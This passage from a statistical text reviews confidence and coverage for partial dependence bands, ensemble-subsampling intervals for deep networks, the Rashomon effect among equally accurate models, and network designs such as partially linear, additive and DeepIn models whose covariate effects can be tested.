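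A simultaneous band should contain the whole curve in 95% of samples. A Bonferroni correction for ten points replaces 1.96 with 2.81, which makes the band 43% wider. Simulating many sets of weights from their estimated normal distribution often gives a smaller multiplier. A pointwise band is suitable for questions about a single value, such as the effect at age 40, but claims about the shape of a curve, such as a peak at 45, require a simultaneous band or a direct test of the difference between points.

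Bands also differ in the sources of variation they include. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, distinguish a band for one fixed model from a band based on refitting. The table also includes the delta method.

| Band | Different training data | Different people to average over | Different random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
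| Delta method | Yes, by approximation | No | No |
| One fixed model | No | Yes | No |
| Refitted models | Yes | Yes | Yes, if each fit has a new start |

The band for a fixed model is based on the standard error of the average prediction at $x$, with the individual predictions treated as a sample. It is appropriate for auditing a particular model. With enough records it becomes very narrow, even if a network trained on new data would give quite a different curve.

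Bands that include only uncertainty about the fitted model can also be too narrow. Molnar and colleagues generated 200 records from a linear function of five covariates, fitted a correct linear model to 126 of them, and averaged its predictions over the other 74. The 95% bands from the coefficients' standard errors contained the true partial dependence only 34% of the time. The bands were 0.15 wide on average, but the choice of records to average over gave the curve an additional standard error of 0.15. With 1,000 records, both sources of error shrank, but coverage was still only 35%. For a Gaussian process, a flexible model that provides its own measure of uncertainty, coverage was 66% with 200 records and 71% with 1,000.

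These figures do not apply directly to PCE plots. In a linear model, averaging over different people shifts the whole partial dependence curve up or down. The PCE is the difference between two points on that curve, so the shift cancels, and the delta-method band is the coefficient's confidence interval multiplied by $d$. With interactions, the shift does not cancel completely. If the effect of smoking had a standard deviation of $10,000 across people, averaging over 1,338 of them would add a standard error of about $273, which is noticeable next to the linear model's standard error of $413 for smoking. The addition is unnecessary if the analyst wants the average effect for these particular 1,338 people.

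Molnar and colleagues' refitting method trains the model about 15 times on random subsets of the data. Each time, it calculates the partial dependence from the records left out of training. The band is centred on the average curve, and its width depends on how much the curves vary. Because the subsets overlap, the method applies Nadeau and Bengio's correction, which is also used in the intervals for permutation importance. With 15 fits that each train on 63.2% of the records, the correction makes the band about 3.1 times as wide.

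The next table shows the coverage of 95% bands in simulations with 1,000 records, a non-linear regression function and 10,000 repetitions. Bootstrap samples are drawn from the records with replacement, and subsamples are drawn without replacement.

| Model | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsamples, uncorrected | Subsamples, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
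| Random forest | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Decision tree | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Across all their settings, Molnar and colleagues found coverage of 33% to 59% for uncorrected bands and 80% to 98% for corrected bands. When every fit used entirely new data, coverage was 95%, so the overlap between subsets caused the shortfall. More refits made the problem worse, because they narrowed the bands without adding information. Molnar and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 refits, and the bootstrap for more cautious bands.

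However, these percentages measure how often the band contained the average curve that the same type of model would produce over many datasets, which may differ from the true curve. The linear model in the table can't reproduce a non-linear function, yet its corrected bootstrap band had 89% coverage. Refitting can't reveal an error that every fit shares, such as flattening caused by a strong penalty on the weights. If the model's predictions are correct on average over datasets, its partial dependence is too, but that condition is hard to check on real data.

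Refitting can still change how an analyst reads a plot. In data on 918 heart patients and controls, the curve from one random forest showed a bump in heart disease risk at around age 50. The average curve from 15 forests was smoother and had a wider band. In an earlier version of the paper, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) found the same widening in a model of wine quality, mainly at very low and very high alcohol levels. None of their simulations included neural networks, whose curves also vary with the random starting weights and the order of the training records. Averaging the plots of many good networks is one way to deal with this variation.

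## Confidence intervals for deep networks and the randomness of training

Deep networks, which have two or more hidden layers, usually have too many weights for a Wald test or a delta-method band. An analyst can still compute a confidence interval for a prediction by training many networks on different parts of the data and measuring how their predictions vary. In simulations, the 95% intervals from one such method had coverage of 93% to 95% for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, but only about 82% for some narrower, deeper networks. These intervals measure how precisely the data determine a prediction but don't identify the covariates it depends on, and networks that predict equally well can use the covariates quite differently.

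### Too many weights for a covariance matrix

A network with ten covariates and hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes has 9,729 weights and intercepts, compared with 21 in the insurance network. Its information matrix would have nearly 95 million entries. The usual estimate of this matrix from 700 records has no inverse. Each record provides information about only one combination of the weights, and 700 combinations can't determine 9,729 numbers.

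The ReLU activation function, $\max(0,z)$, also gives each hidden node a continuous range of equivalent weights, even if no node is redundant. For example, doubling a node's incoming weights and intercept and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction the same. Early stopping and dropout, which switches off random nodes during training, are also common, and both invalidate the likelihood formulas. Methods for deep networks therefore put intervals around predictions instead of weights.

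### Sample, random start and architecture

Suppose a hospital's network estimates a patient's risk of readmission at 30%. Training the network on other patients would have given a different figure. Retraining it on the same patients would also change the figure, because training starts from random weights, processes the records in random order and may use dropout. So would changing the number of layers or nodes.

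For a fixed architecture, the variance of the prediction $\hat f(x)$ has two parts:

$$
\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[\hat f(x)\mid D]\big)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x)\mid D)\big],
$$

where $D$ is the training data. The first part is the variation between samples, after averaging over the randomness of training. The second is the variation between training runs on the same sample. If their standard deviations are 3 and 4 percentage points, a single network's prediction has a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging 100 networks trained on the same sample reduces this to 3.03 points. The average removes nearly all the randomness of training but none of the sampling variation.

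Retraining a network several times on one dataset measures only the variance from the randomness of training. Training one network on each of several resampled datasets mixes that variance with the variance from sampling the data. To separate them, an analyst has to train several networks on each resampled dataset.

The formula leaves out the architecture because the analyst chooses it. An interval calculated for one architecture does not account for the different result another might have given, unless the analyst chooses the architecture again within every resample.

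### Ensemble subsampling

The ensemble subsampling method of Meng and Li (2025), in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*, estimates the average outcome for people with given covariate values $x_*$. It works for continuous outcomes, yes-or-no outcomes and counts. The network's output is on a transformed scale for some of these, such as the log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. The steps are:

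1. Draw $B$ random subsets of $r$ records from the $n$ available, without replacement within a subset.
2. Train a network on each subset and calculate its output at $x_*$, $\hat f^b(x_*)$.
3. Average the $B$ outputs to get $\hat f^B(x_*)$.
4. For each record $i$, calculate the covariance $\hat V_i$ between the outputs and an indicator $J_{bi}$, which is 1 if subset $b$ includes the record and 0 otherwise.
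5. Combine the covariances into a variance, $\hat\sigma^2$.
6. Take $\hat f^B(x_*)\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma$ and convert both ends to a probability or an expected count.

The variance in step 5 is

$$
\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n(n-1)}{(n-r)^2}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n\hat V_i^2-\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{b=1}^B\big(Z_{bi}-\hat V_i\big)^2\right],
$$

where $Z_{bi}=(J_{bi}-\bar J_i)(\hat f^b(x_*)-\hat f^B(x_*))$, $\bar J_i$ is the share of subsets that include record $i$, and $\hat V_i$ is the average of $Z_{bi}$ over the subsets.

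A large $\hat V_i$ means that the prediction depends heavily on record $i$, so a sample with someone else in that place could have given a different result. The sample mean provides a simple check of the formula. If each "network" just returns the mean outcome of its subset, and $B$ covers all possible subsets, then

$$
\hat V_i=\frac{n-r}{n(n-1)}\,(y_i-\bar y).
$$

Squaring, summing and multiplying by the factor in front gives exactly $s^2/n$, the usual squared standard error of a mean, where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the outcomes.

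The second term in the brackets corrects for bias. With a limited number of subsets, each $\hat V_i$ contains random error, and squaring makes these errors add up instead of cancelling. In one simulation with 700 records and 1,400 subsets, the average standard error was 0.40 without the correction and 0.31 with it. The actual standard deviation of the estimates was also 0.31.

If each network has its own random start, the randomness of training adds to the error in $\hat V_i$, and the correction removes this added error too. The interval therefore applies to the average of the $B$ networks, and a single network would vary more.

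Meng and Li trained one network in about two seconds in a typical setting, so training 1,400 networks would take about 45 minutes on one processor. The networks don't depend on one another, so several processors can share the work.

### What the theory assumes

Meng and Li prove that the averaged output is approximately normally distributed around the true value in large samples, for almost all values of the covariates. Their proof relies on assumptions about the regression function, the network and the training.

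The regression function must be a composition of smooth functions, each of which may depend on only a few inputs. The function that is hardest to estimate determines how fast the network's error can shrink. In one example, a function of 24 covariates is composed of twice-differentiable functions with at most four inputs each. The squared error can then shrink at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the typical error takes 16 times as many records. Without this structure, the rate for 24 covariates would be $n^{-1/7}$, and halving the error would take about 16,000 times as many.

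The network must be sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. In the same example, the number of non-zero weights can grow only in proportion to $\sqrt n\log n$, which is about 170 for 700 records. The theory doesn't fix the constant of proportionality, but ordinary training rarely sets any weight to exactly zero. Meng and Li use dropout and weight decay, which they argue keep the network close to sparse.

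Training must also bring the loss close to the lowest value such a network can reach, and the gap must shrink about as fast as the squared error. Analysts can't check this, because they don't know that lowest value. Meng and Li describe it as a technical condition rather than a claim about how gradient descent behaves.

Two further assumptions concern the subsets. Each record must have at least a minimum influence on the prediction, and the subsets must be large enough to make bias negligible but still much smaller than the full sample. The theory also assumes that the average trained network is about as close to the truth at $x_*$ as the best network of its type. Simulations suggest that this last assumption is the most likely to cause trouble.

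### Coverage in simulations

Meng and Li simulated ten independent covariates, three of which affected the outcome. They calculated intervals for 80 fixed test points and repeated the whole procedure on 300 new datasets. Each ensemble contained 1,400 networks with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes. The binomial outcome was the number of successes in five trials.

| Outcome | Records | Coverage, subsets of $n^{0.8}$ | Coverage, subsets of $n^{0.9}$ |
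|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (logistic) | 400 | 91.7% | 94.6% |
| Yes or no (logistic) | 700 | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Count (Poisson) | 400 | 88.6% | 94.3% |
| Count (Poisson) | 700 | 90.7% | 94.5% |
| Binomial | 400 | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Binomial | 700 | 93.2% | 93.5% |

With 700 records, the smaller subsets contain about 189 and the larger ones about 364. The larger subsets gave coverage close to 95% in every row. These figures are averages over the test points, so coverage may be lower for some kinds of people.

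The intervals were wide, averaging 39 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome with 400 records and 26 with 700. An ordinary bootstrap gave even wider intervals, 57 and 40 points, with slightly higher coverage. A Bayesian neural network was much less reliable, with coverage falling from 98% at 400 records to 66% at 700.

Coverage was lower for deeper networks. With 700 records, subsets of $n^{0.9}$ records and layers of 30 nodes each, coverage for the yes-or-no outcome was 87% with two hidden layers and 82% with four. For counts it fell from 91% to 85%. The standard errors were still accurate, so the loss of coverage came from bias. The intervals had about the right width but were off-centre. If the centre is off by one standard error, a 95% interval contains the true value only 83% of the time.

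More data doesn't necessarily improve coverage. With a dropout rate of 50%, coverage for the yes-or-no outcome was 93% with 400 records but 86% with 700. The extra records made the intervals narrower, but the heavy dropout still kept the networks from fitting the true function. With 700 records, more training raised coverage from 90% after 300 passes through the data to 94.5% after 700 passes.

On real data, an analyst can see the width of an interval but not its bias. One partial check is to compare ensembles trained with weaker penalties, for longer, or on larger subsets. If the predictions change systematically with these settings, that suggests bias.

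### Readmission to intensive care

Meng and Li applied the method to 2,632 intensive-care patients at one US hospital, 44% of whom returned to intensive care at least once. The ten covariates included age, laboratory results and two measures of severity. Each ensemble had 3,000 networks, trained on subsets of 979 patients, and predicted the risk for patients left out of training.

The networks and a random forest ranked patients by risk equally well, each with an area under the ROC curve of 0.84. This area is the probability that a readmitted patient gets a higher predicted risk than one who isn't readmitted. The networks' intervals were narrower, with an average width of 12 percentage points against 23 for the forest. With 46 covariates, the networks' intervals were wider, averaging 31 points against the forest's 16. The intervals' coverage for real patients is unknown, so the narrower ones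 aren't necessarily better.

The intervals varied a lot in width between patients. Of the five patients with the widest intervals, two had extreme glucose levels and three had extremely high white blood cell counts. The networks had few similar patients to learn from, so their predictions for these patients varied more.

Meng and Li also used the ensemble at a second hospital, where only 111 of 2,289 patients returned to intensive care. It predicted a risk above 50% for 92% of the patients who returned and for 10% of those who didn't. These percentages imply that only about a third of the patients with a predicted risk above 50% returned, so those predictions were too high. The intervals measure uncertainty about the average outcome at the first hospital, so they can't account for a different relationship between covariates and outcome at another.

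### Survival times

Ghosal, Meng and Li (2026), in *Beyond Consistency*, extended the method to survival times, such as the time from diagnosis to death. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, so their survival times are only partly known. The Cox model handles this by describing the hazard, the rate of death at time $t$ among patients still alive:

$$
\lambda(t\mid x)=\lambda_0(t)\,e^{g(x)}.
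$$

The baseline hazard $\lambda_0(t)$ is the same for everyone. In the standard Cox model, $g$ is a weighted sum of the covariates, but here it is a network. The difference $g(x_1)-g(x_2)$ between two patients is the logarithm of their hazard ratio. The variance of the estimated difference is the sum of the two estimates' variances minus twice their covariance, which Ghosal and colleagues estimate from the same subsets.

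In simulations with 800 or 1,000 patients, intervals for $g$ at a single point had 87% to 91% coverage with subsets of size $n^{0.85}$, and 92% to 95% with subsets of size $n^{0.95}$. Intervals for differences between two patients had 91% to 97% coverage. Some of the bias probably cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

With 800 patients, subsets of $n^{0.95}$ contain 72% of the sample. Coverage fell sharply as the subsets approached the size of the full sample, because nearly identical subsets provide little information about how the prediction depends on each record. Small subsets also gave poor coverage, since networks trained on them were more biased. The theory gives a range of suitable sizes, but it depends on the unknown smoothness of the true function, so analysts have to use simulations to choose a size.

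Ghosal and colleagues also report that the method is more accurate than several alternatives, but the figures are hard to interpret. In one setting, the mean absolute error was 0.11, although the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.40. Normally distributed estimates with that standard deviation would have a mean absolute error of at least 0.32. The 0.11 may be the error of the average of many repeated estimates, rather than the typical error of a single estimate.

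The application trained the networks on data from 1,454 lung cancer patients. It compares a reference patient, a 65-year-old man who had chemotherapy, with otherwise identical patients of other ages, and does the same for tumour size, smoking history and BMI. This gives a hazard-ratio curve for each covariate, with a pointwise 95% band. Unlike a partial dependence plot, the curve shows the effect for one kind of patient instead of an average over everyone.

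The variance formula needs only one number from each network, so an analyst could in principle also use it for a partial covariate effect, though neither paper tests this.

### Intervals for means and intervals for outcomes

Conformal prediction gives an interval for a single new outcome rather than for an average. In its simplest version, the analyst holds back some records from training and calculates the network's absolute error on each. With 199 such records, the 190th smallest error becomes the half-width of a 95% prediction interval. If a new record comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 among all the errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 190 smallest.

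This guarantee holds for any network, however deep or badly trained, although a bad network gives wide intervals. It applies only on average over the population. If a fifth of the population smokes, coverage could be 99% for non-smokers and 79% for smokers and still be 95% overall.

The two kinds of interval differ most in large samples, where a confidence interval for average charges at given covariate values can become very narrow. A prediction interval stays wide because people with the same covariates still have different charges. With normal errors of the size found for the insurance network, a 95% prediction interval would extend about $9,100 on either side of the prediction. For a patient with a 30% risk of readmission, a prediction set would usually have to contain both outcomes, since a set without readmission would be wrong for 30% of such patients. Meng and Li argue that the interval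 for the mean is more useful to doctors, who base decisions on the level of risk.

Neither interval shows which covariate drove the prediction, because both describe only the predicted value. If two covariates are almost identical, one network can use the first and another the second, and their predictions and intervals would be nearly the same. Similarly, the wide intervals for patients with extreme glucose levels do not show that glucose raised their predicted risk. An interval for the difference between two predictions, as in the lung cancer curves, does describe a covariate's effect, but only on predictions for the chosen people.

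### Equally accurate models

Many different models can be equally accurate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers now study it through the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest.

The earlier example $Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$ shows how varied this set can be. Suppose the noise has a variance of one, the covariates have a correlation of 0.99, and a model predicts $aX_1+(2-a)X_2$. Its mean squared error is

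$$
1+0.02\,(a-1)^2 .
$$

With a tolerance of 5%, every model with $a$ between −0.58 and 2.58 is near-best. In some of these models, $X_1$ has a negative effect, although its true effect is positive.

This range has a different meaning from a confidence interval. With 10,000 records, a linear regression would estimate the coefficient of $X_1$ with a standard error of about 0.07, so a typical 95% interval would run from 0.86 to 1.14. More records would narrow this interval but not the near-best range, which depends on the tolerance the analyst accepts.

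### How much retrained networks disagree

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) reports on groups of 100 networks, trained on three tabular and two image datasets, that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the data or the nodes that dropout switched off. Different starting weights often produced fewer near-best networks, because accuracy varied more, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. On the tabular datasets, different starting weights also generally led to the least agreement about which covariates mattered most. The number of near-best networks is therefore a poor measure of how much they disagree.

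Ambiguity, the usual measure of disagreement, is the share of records for which at least two of the networks predict different classes. It depends strongly on the number of networks. If each of 100 networks has an independent 1% chance of giving an unusual answer for a record, there is a 63% chance that they don't all agree, even though any two of them disagree only 2% of the time.

How much the predictions disagree also depends on the task. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that the random seed affected the predictions for 1.2% of blood-cell images with one type of network and 50% of breast ultrasound images with another.

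*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five networks trained with different random seeds on data from online courses. Their performance was indistinguishable, but the importance of each covariate varied considerably between networks. Rerunning the explanation method on the same network changed these importances much less.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that the amount of data affects whether SHAP values vary more from retraining the model or from recalculating them, which relies on random samples of records. Retraining generally mattered more on datasets with 392 and 988 records, and recalculation mattered more on two with about 45,000. In one example, two SHAP runs for the same trained model and loan applicant had no covariate in common among their top three. An analyst can reduce the variation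 from recalculation by using more background records, but only retraining shows how much the network itself would change.

An extreme case is *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of only 13 coral samples. It selected covariates by the slopes of a trained network and measured how closely the selections from different random seeds agreed, on a scale where 0 means random choice and 1 means identical sets. The score was between 0.00 and 0.06. A t-test always selected the same covariates from the same data because it has no random start, but this consistency doesn't show that it chose the right ones.

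### Averaging effect plots over near-best models

Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, use the near-best set to draw an effect plot. Their software trains up to about 20 models of different types and keeps those whose error is at most 5% above the lowest. It then averages their partial dependence curves. To obtain an interval, it repeatedly resamples these models with replacement, averages their curves each time, and takes the middle 95% of the averages at each point.

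The records stay the same throughout, so the interval doesn't measure sampling uncertainty.

| Interval | What it is for | What varies | Effect of more records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble subsampling | The true average outcome at given covariate values | The sample | Becomes narrower |
| Conformal prediction | One new person's outcome | The sample and the new outcome | Remains at least as wide as the noise requires |
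| Averaged near-best profile | The average curve of similar models | The models in the set | May not become narrower |

The interval also does not show the range of the near-best curves. With 21 models, its half-width is only about 0.43 times the standard deviation of their curves. If the curves are roughly normally distributed at each point, about two-thirds of them lie outside the interval there. Adding models narrows the interval, even if they disagree just as much.

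Cavus and colleagues tested the method on 35 datasets and measured how much of the best model's curve lay inside the interval. They call this share the coverage rate, although coverage usually means how often an interval contains the true value, and the best model's curve is only an estimate. The share was below 70% in 15 of the 29 datasets with a reported result. It tended to be lower when a larger proportion of the models was near-best, which Cavus and colleagues attribute to greater diversity among the models.

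The way the interval is calculated explains part of the pattern. With two models, a quarter of the resamples contain only the best one, so the middle 95% has to include its curve. With three models, 1 in 27 resamples (3.7%) contain only the best one, which is still more than the 2.5% left out at each end. With four, it is 1 in 256, and the best model's curve can fall outside the interval. In the results, the share was at least 96% for every dataset with two or three near-best models, and as low as 43% for those with four.

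The disagreement is clearer in the forest fire data, where the best model predicted slightly less damage at higher temperatures, while the average curve rose. Only 30% of the best model's curve was inside the interval. However, 21 of the 22 models were near-best, which may mean that none of them predicted the damage well.

The models in this study were mainly based on decision trees, but an analyst could use the same approach for networks with different random starts or architectures. Plotting the individual curves as well as their average would show whether the networks' estimated effects differ in direction or only in size.

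## Networks designed so that covariate effects can be tested

Networks that predict equally well can imply different effects for the same covariate, because an ordinary network has no part that represents that effect alone. An analyst can add such a part before training. A partially linear network gives a few chosen covariates ordinary regression coefficients, and an additive network gives every covariate its own curve. Another design first combines the covariates linearly through a matrix with one column per covariate. Some of these designs rule out interactions. The quality of the confidence intervals also differs between designs. Coverage was close to 95% in simulations of one partially linear model, but in one R package for additive networks, the width of the intervals depends on a setting that the user chooses.

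### Coefficients for a few chosen covariates

A partially linear network divides the covariates into those of interest, $X$, and the rest, $W$. For a continuous outcome the model is

$$
Y=\beta^TX+\varphi(W)+\varepsilon,
$$

where $\varphi$ is a deep network. Different weights can still give the same $\varphi$, but this doesn't affect $\beta$, which has a single true value unless $W$ determines some combination of the covariates in $X$. An analyst can therefore test each coefficient as in linear regression.

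Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Regression Models with Interval-Censored Failure Time Data*, use this design when researchers know only that an event happened between two examinations. For example, a patient who was healthy in March and had dementia in September developed it at some point in between. The model describes the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up from the start of the study to time $t$:

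$$
\Lambda(t\mid X,W)=G\big[\Lambda(t)\,e^{\beta^TX+\varphi(W)}\big].
$$

The baseline $\Lambda(t)$ is a smooth increasing curve, and the analyst chooses $G$. With $G(x)=x$, the model is a Cox model in which a network replaces part of the weighted sum, and $e^{\beta_j}$ is a hazard ratio. With $G(x)=\log(1+x)$, the coefficients describe the odds of the event.

To get standard errors, Yuan and colleagues change $\beta$ slightly, refit the baseline and the network, and record how much each person's log-likelihood changes. The squares and products of these changes estimate the information about $\beta$, so they don't need to invert a matrix for all the network's weights. In large samples $\hat\beta$ is normally distributed with the smallest variance possible in this model. This requires the network's error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, as with tests on lost accuracy.

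They simulated 200 datasets for each setting, with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5. The table gives results for the coefficient of 0.5 in the proportional hazards version, along with those from a model that assumes linear effects of $W$. They trained the networks on 64% of the records.

| True effects of $W$ | Records | Bias | Standard deviation | Coverage | Bias, linear model | Standard deviation, linear model |
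|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 covariates, linear | 500 | 0.011 | 0.086 | 98.5% | 0.008 | 0.086 |
| 4 covariates, linear | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.059 | 96.5% | 0.023 | 0.060 |
| 10 covariates, linear | 500 | 0.056 | 0.096 | 93.0% | 0.023 | 0.089 |
| 10 covariates, linear | 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 95.9% | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| 10 covariates, non-linear | 500 | −0.003 | 0.093 | 94.4% | −0.092 | 0.080 |
| 10 covariates, non-linear | 1,000 | −0.035 | 0.060 | 92.7% | −0.115 | 0.049 |

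Across all settings, coverage was between 91.9% and 98.5%. If true coverage were 95%, estimates from 200 datasets would usually fall between 92% and 98%. The network's estimates varied only slightly more than the linear model's when a linear model was enough, and they avoided most of the linear model's bias when the effects were non-linear.

The bias in the last row is still a concern. In the two settings with ten covariates and some non-linear effects, both versions of the model gave estimates of both coefficients that were closer to zero with 1,000 records than with 500. In theory, this bias eventually becomes negligible. But if it stayed at 0.035 while the standard deviation halved, coverage would fall to about 78%.

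### When the network fits too little

Yuan and colleagues describe simulations in which $X$ is independent of $W$. Correlation between them would make the effect of $X$ harder to estimate. Suppose that $Y=\theta X+W+\varepsilon$ and $X=W+V$, where $W$, $V$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and each have variance 1. If a penalty lets the network learn only $0.9W$, the coefficient of $X$ absorbs part of the missing $0.1W$, and the estimate of $\theta$ is too high by 0.05. With 10,000 records the standard error is about 0.01, so a 95% interval would almost never contain the true value.

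Double machine learning reduces this bias by training a second network, $\hat m$, to predict $X$ from $W$. With $\hat g$ as the first network, the estimate is

$$
\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i\big(y_i-\hat g(w_i)\big)\big(x_i-\hat m(w_i)\big)}{\sum_i x_i\big(x_i-\hat m(w_i)\big)}.
$$

If the second network also learns only $0.9W$, the bias falls from 0.05 to about 0.009, because the bias now depends on the product of the two networks' errors. Shah and Peters's two-regression test works for the same reason. *Debiased Machine Learning for Count Data* (2026) applies this approach to counts and compares it with a naive network fit. In this setting, $e^\theta$ is a ratio of expected counts.

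### A doubtful result for age

Yuan and colleagues applied their model to 938 people with mild cognitive impairment, some of whom later developed Alzheimer's disease. Age, sex and the number of copies of the risk gene APOE ε4 each had their own coefficient, while eleven other covariates, including nine cognitive test scores, went into the network. The coefficient for age was significant, at 0.089 with a standard error of 0.029. Four other methods gave standard errors between 0.073 and 0.403, and the effect of age was not significant in any of them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these methods may be wrong, since age is a well-known risk factor.

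A rough calculation suggests that their own standard errors are too small. In a proportional hazards model, each event adds at most 0.25 to the information about a yes-or-no covariate. At most 359 people developed the disease during the study, so the standard error for sex should be at least about $1/\sqrt{359\times0.25}=0.106$, even if the exact dates were known, but the reported figure in the proportional hazards version is 0.048. For age, which has a variance of one after scaling, the same reasoning gives about 0.053 instead of the reported 0.029. The age estimate in that version, 0.092, would then be only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

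One possible cause is randomness in refitting the network, which adds noise to the changes in log-likelihood. Squaring the changes makes this noise look like information. The simulations showed no such problem, since their average standard error was close to the actual standard deviation.

### One curve for each covariate

An additive network has a separate subnetwork for each covariate and adds up their outputs:

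$$
\mathbb E[Y\mid X]=h^{-1}\big(\alpha+f_1(X_1)+\dots+f_p(X_p)\big).
$$

The function $h^{-1}$ has the same role as the output function $\phi_o$ in an ordinary network. Each $f_j$ averages to zero over the data. On the scale of the sum, $f_j$ is the whole effect of covariate $j$, and the same function applies to everyone. An analyst can plot it directly, without averaging predictions over unrealistic combinations of covariates.

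*neuralGAM* (Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo, 2026) describes an R package that fits such networks by backfitting. For each covariate in turn, the software subtracts the other covariates' curves from the outcome, trains that covariate's subnetwork on the remainder for one pass through the data, and centres the result. It repeats this until the curves stop changing appreciably. For yes-or-no outcomes and counts, an outer loop also updates the target and the weight of each record. Users can give some covariates straight-line effects instead of subnetworks.

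The package calculates intervals with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout normally applies only during training, but here it stays on for prediction. It runs each subnetwork many times, calculates the standard deviation of the outputs at each value of the covariate, and draws the 95% interval at 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the curve.

It is doubtful that these are confidence intervals in the usual sense. For a subnetwork with one hidden layer, output weights $\gamma_k$ and node values $h_k(x)$, a dropout rate of $r$ gives a variance of

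$$
\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_k\gamma_k^2\,h_k(x)^2 .
$$

The number of records does not appear in this formula, although it can influence the weights. With the same weights, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the interval 3.3 times narrower without any new data. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo used a rate of 0.1 for simulated data and 0.01 for flight-delay data. They took the narrow intervals for the flight data as a sign of reliable uncertainty estimates, but the low rate may explain much of the narrowness.

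They plotted the intervals alongside the true curves for one dataset but did not check coverage. Their simulation used three known curves, $x^2$, $2x$ and $\sin x$, so they could have repeated it and counted how often the intervals contained the true values.

*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) bases its intervals more closely on regression theory. It trains several networks and treats the last layer of each as a small regression, with the earlier layers held fixed. It combines the uncertainty from these regressions with the variation between networks. The regressions don't include uncertainty about the earlier layers, so only the variation between networks can account for it.

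### Explainable boosting machines as an alternative

An explainable boosting machine is also an additive model, but it builds each curve from small decision trees. Standard boosting fits each new tree to the remaining errors and adds it to the model. Analysts usually get intervals by refitting the model to many bootstrap samples, which is slow and has little theoretical support.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, average the trees instead of adding them up. As the number of trees grows, the curve for covariate $k$ approaches a weighted sum of the outcomes:

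$$
\hat f_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n r_{ki}(x)\,y_i .
$$

If the weights $r_{ki}(x)$ do not depend on the noise in the outcomes, the standard error is the noise's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\sum_i r_{ki}(x)^2}$. One version of the method needs a correction because averaging shrinks the curves. Another avoids the need for one by leaving out a covariate's earlier trees when fitting a new tree for that covariate. The software groups each covariate's values into at most a few hundred bins, so the time to calculate an interval does not grow with the number of records.

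The theory assumes that the true function is additive, that the noise has the same variance everywhere, and that the trees' split points do not depend on the noise. The curves of different covariates must also be distinguishable, which strong correlations between the covariates can prevent.

The next table compares the version without shrinkage with a bootstrap of the standard method, using 1,000 simulated records and ten repetitions.

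| | 5 covariates, new method | 5 covariates, bootstrap | 20 covariates, new method | 20 covariates, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95.1% | 29.0% | 94.8% | 51.1% |
| Average width | 2.61 | 0.39 | 3.90 | 0.80 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.661 | 0.514 | 1.004 | 0.583 |
| Time in seconds | 3.0 | 26.4 | 11.6 | 43.1 |

The new method is faster and has much better coverage, but its predictions are less accurate and its intervals are five to seven times as wide.

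The comparison may also be unfair to the bootstrap. For both methods, the mean squared error rises by a nearly constant amount with every five covariates, and extrapolating to zero covariates gives an error of about 0.25. If the error were measured against the true function, it should be almost zero at that point. This suggests that Fang and colleagues measured errors, and probably coverage, against new outcomes that contain noise. Even a correct bootstrap confidence interval would miss most such outcomes.

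Fang and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the confidence intervals. They found coverage close to 95% in 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 records with four covariates. For continuous outcomes with constant noise, their method therefore has better support than the dropout intervals in neuralGAM. Unlike neuralGAM, it does not yet handle yes-or-no outcomes or counts.

### Testing the columns of a matrix

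Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, propose a design called DeepIn, which allows interactions. It multiplies the covariates by a matrix $B$ before they enter a deep network $g$:

$$
Y\sim g(BX).
$$

Each row of $B$ defines a linear combination of the covariates, and each column contains one covariate's weights in all the combinations. During training, penalties push whole rows and columns to zero, which removes the corresponding combinations and covariates. If $B$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the covariates unchanged, DeepIn is an ordinary network.

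The matrix is not identifiable, because $g$ can undo any reversible change to the combinations. For an invertible matrix $A$,

$$
g(BX)=\tilde g(ABX),\qquad \tilde g(z)=g(A^{-1}z).
$$

For example, the network could make the same predictions from $X_1$ and $X_2$ as from their sum and difference. A standard error for a single entry of $B$ is therefore meaningless without further conditions. But column $j$ of $AB$ is $A$ times column $j$ of $B$, so one is zero exactly when the other is. The null hypothesis that a covariate's column is zero is the same for every version of the matrix.

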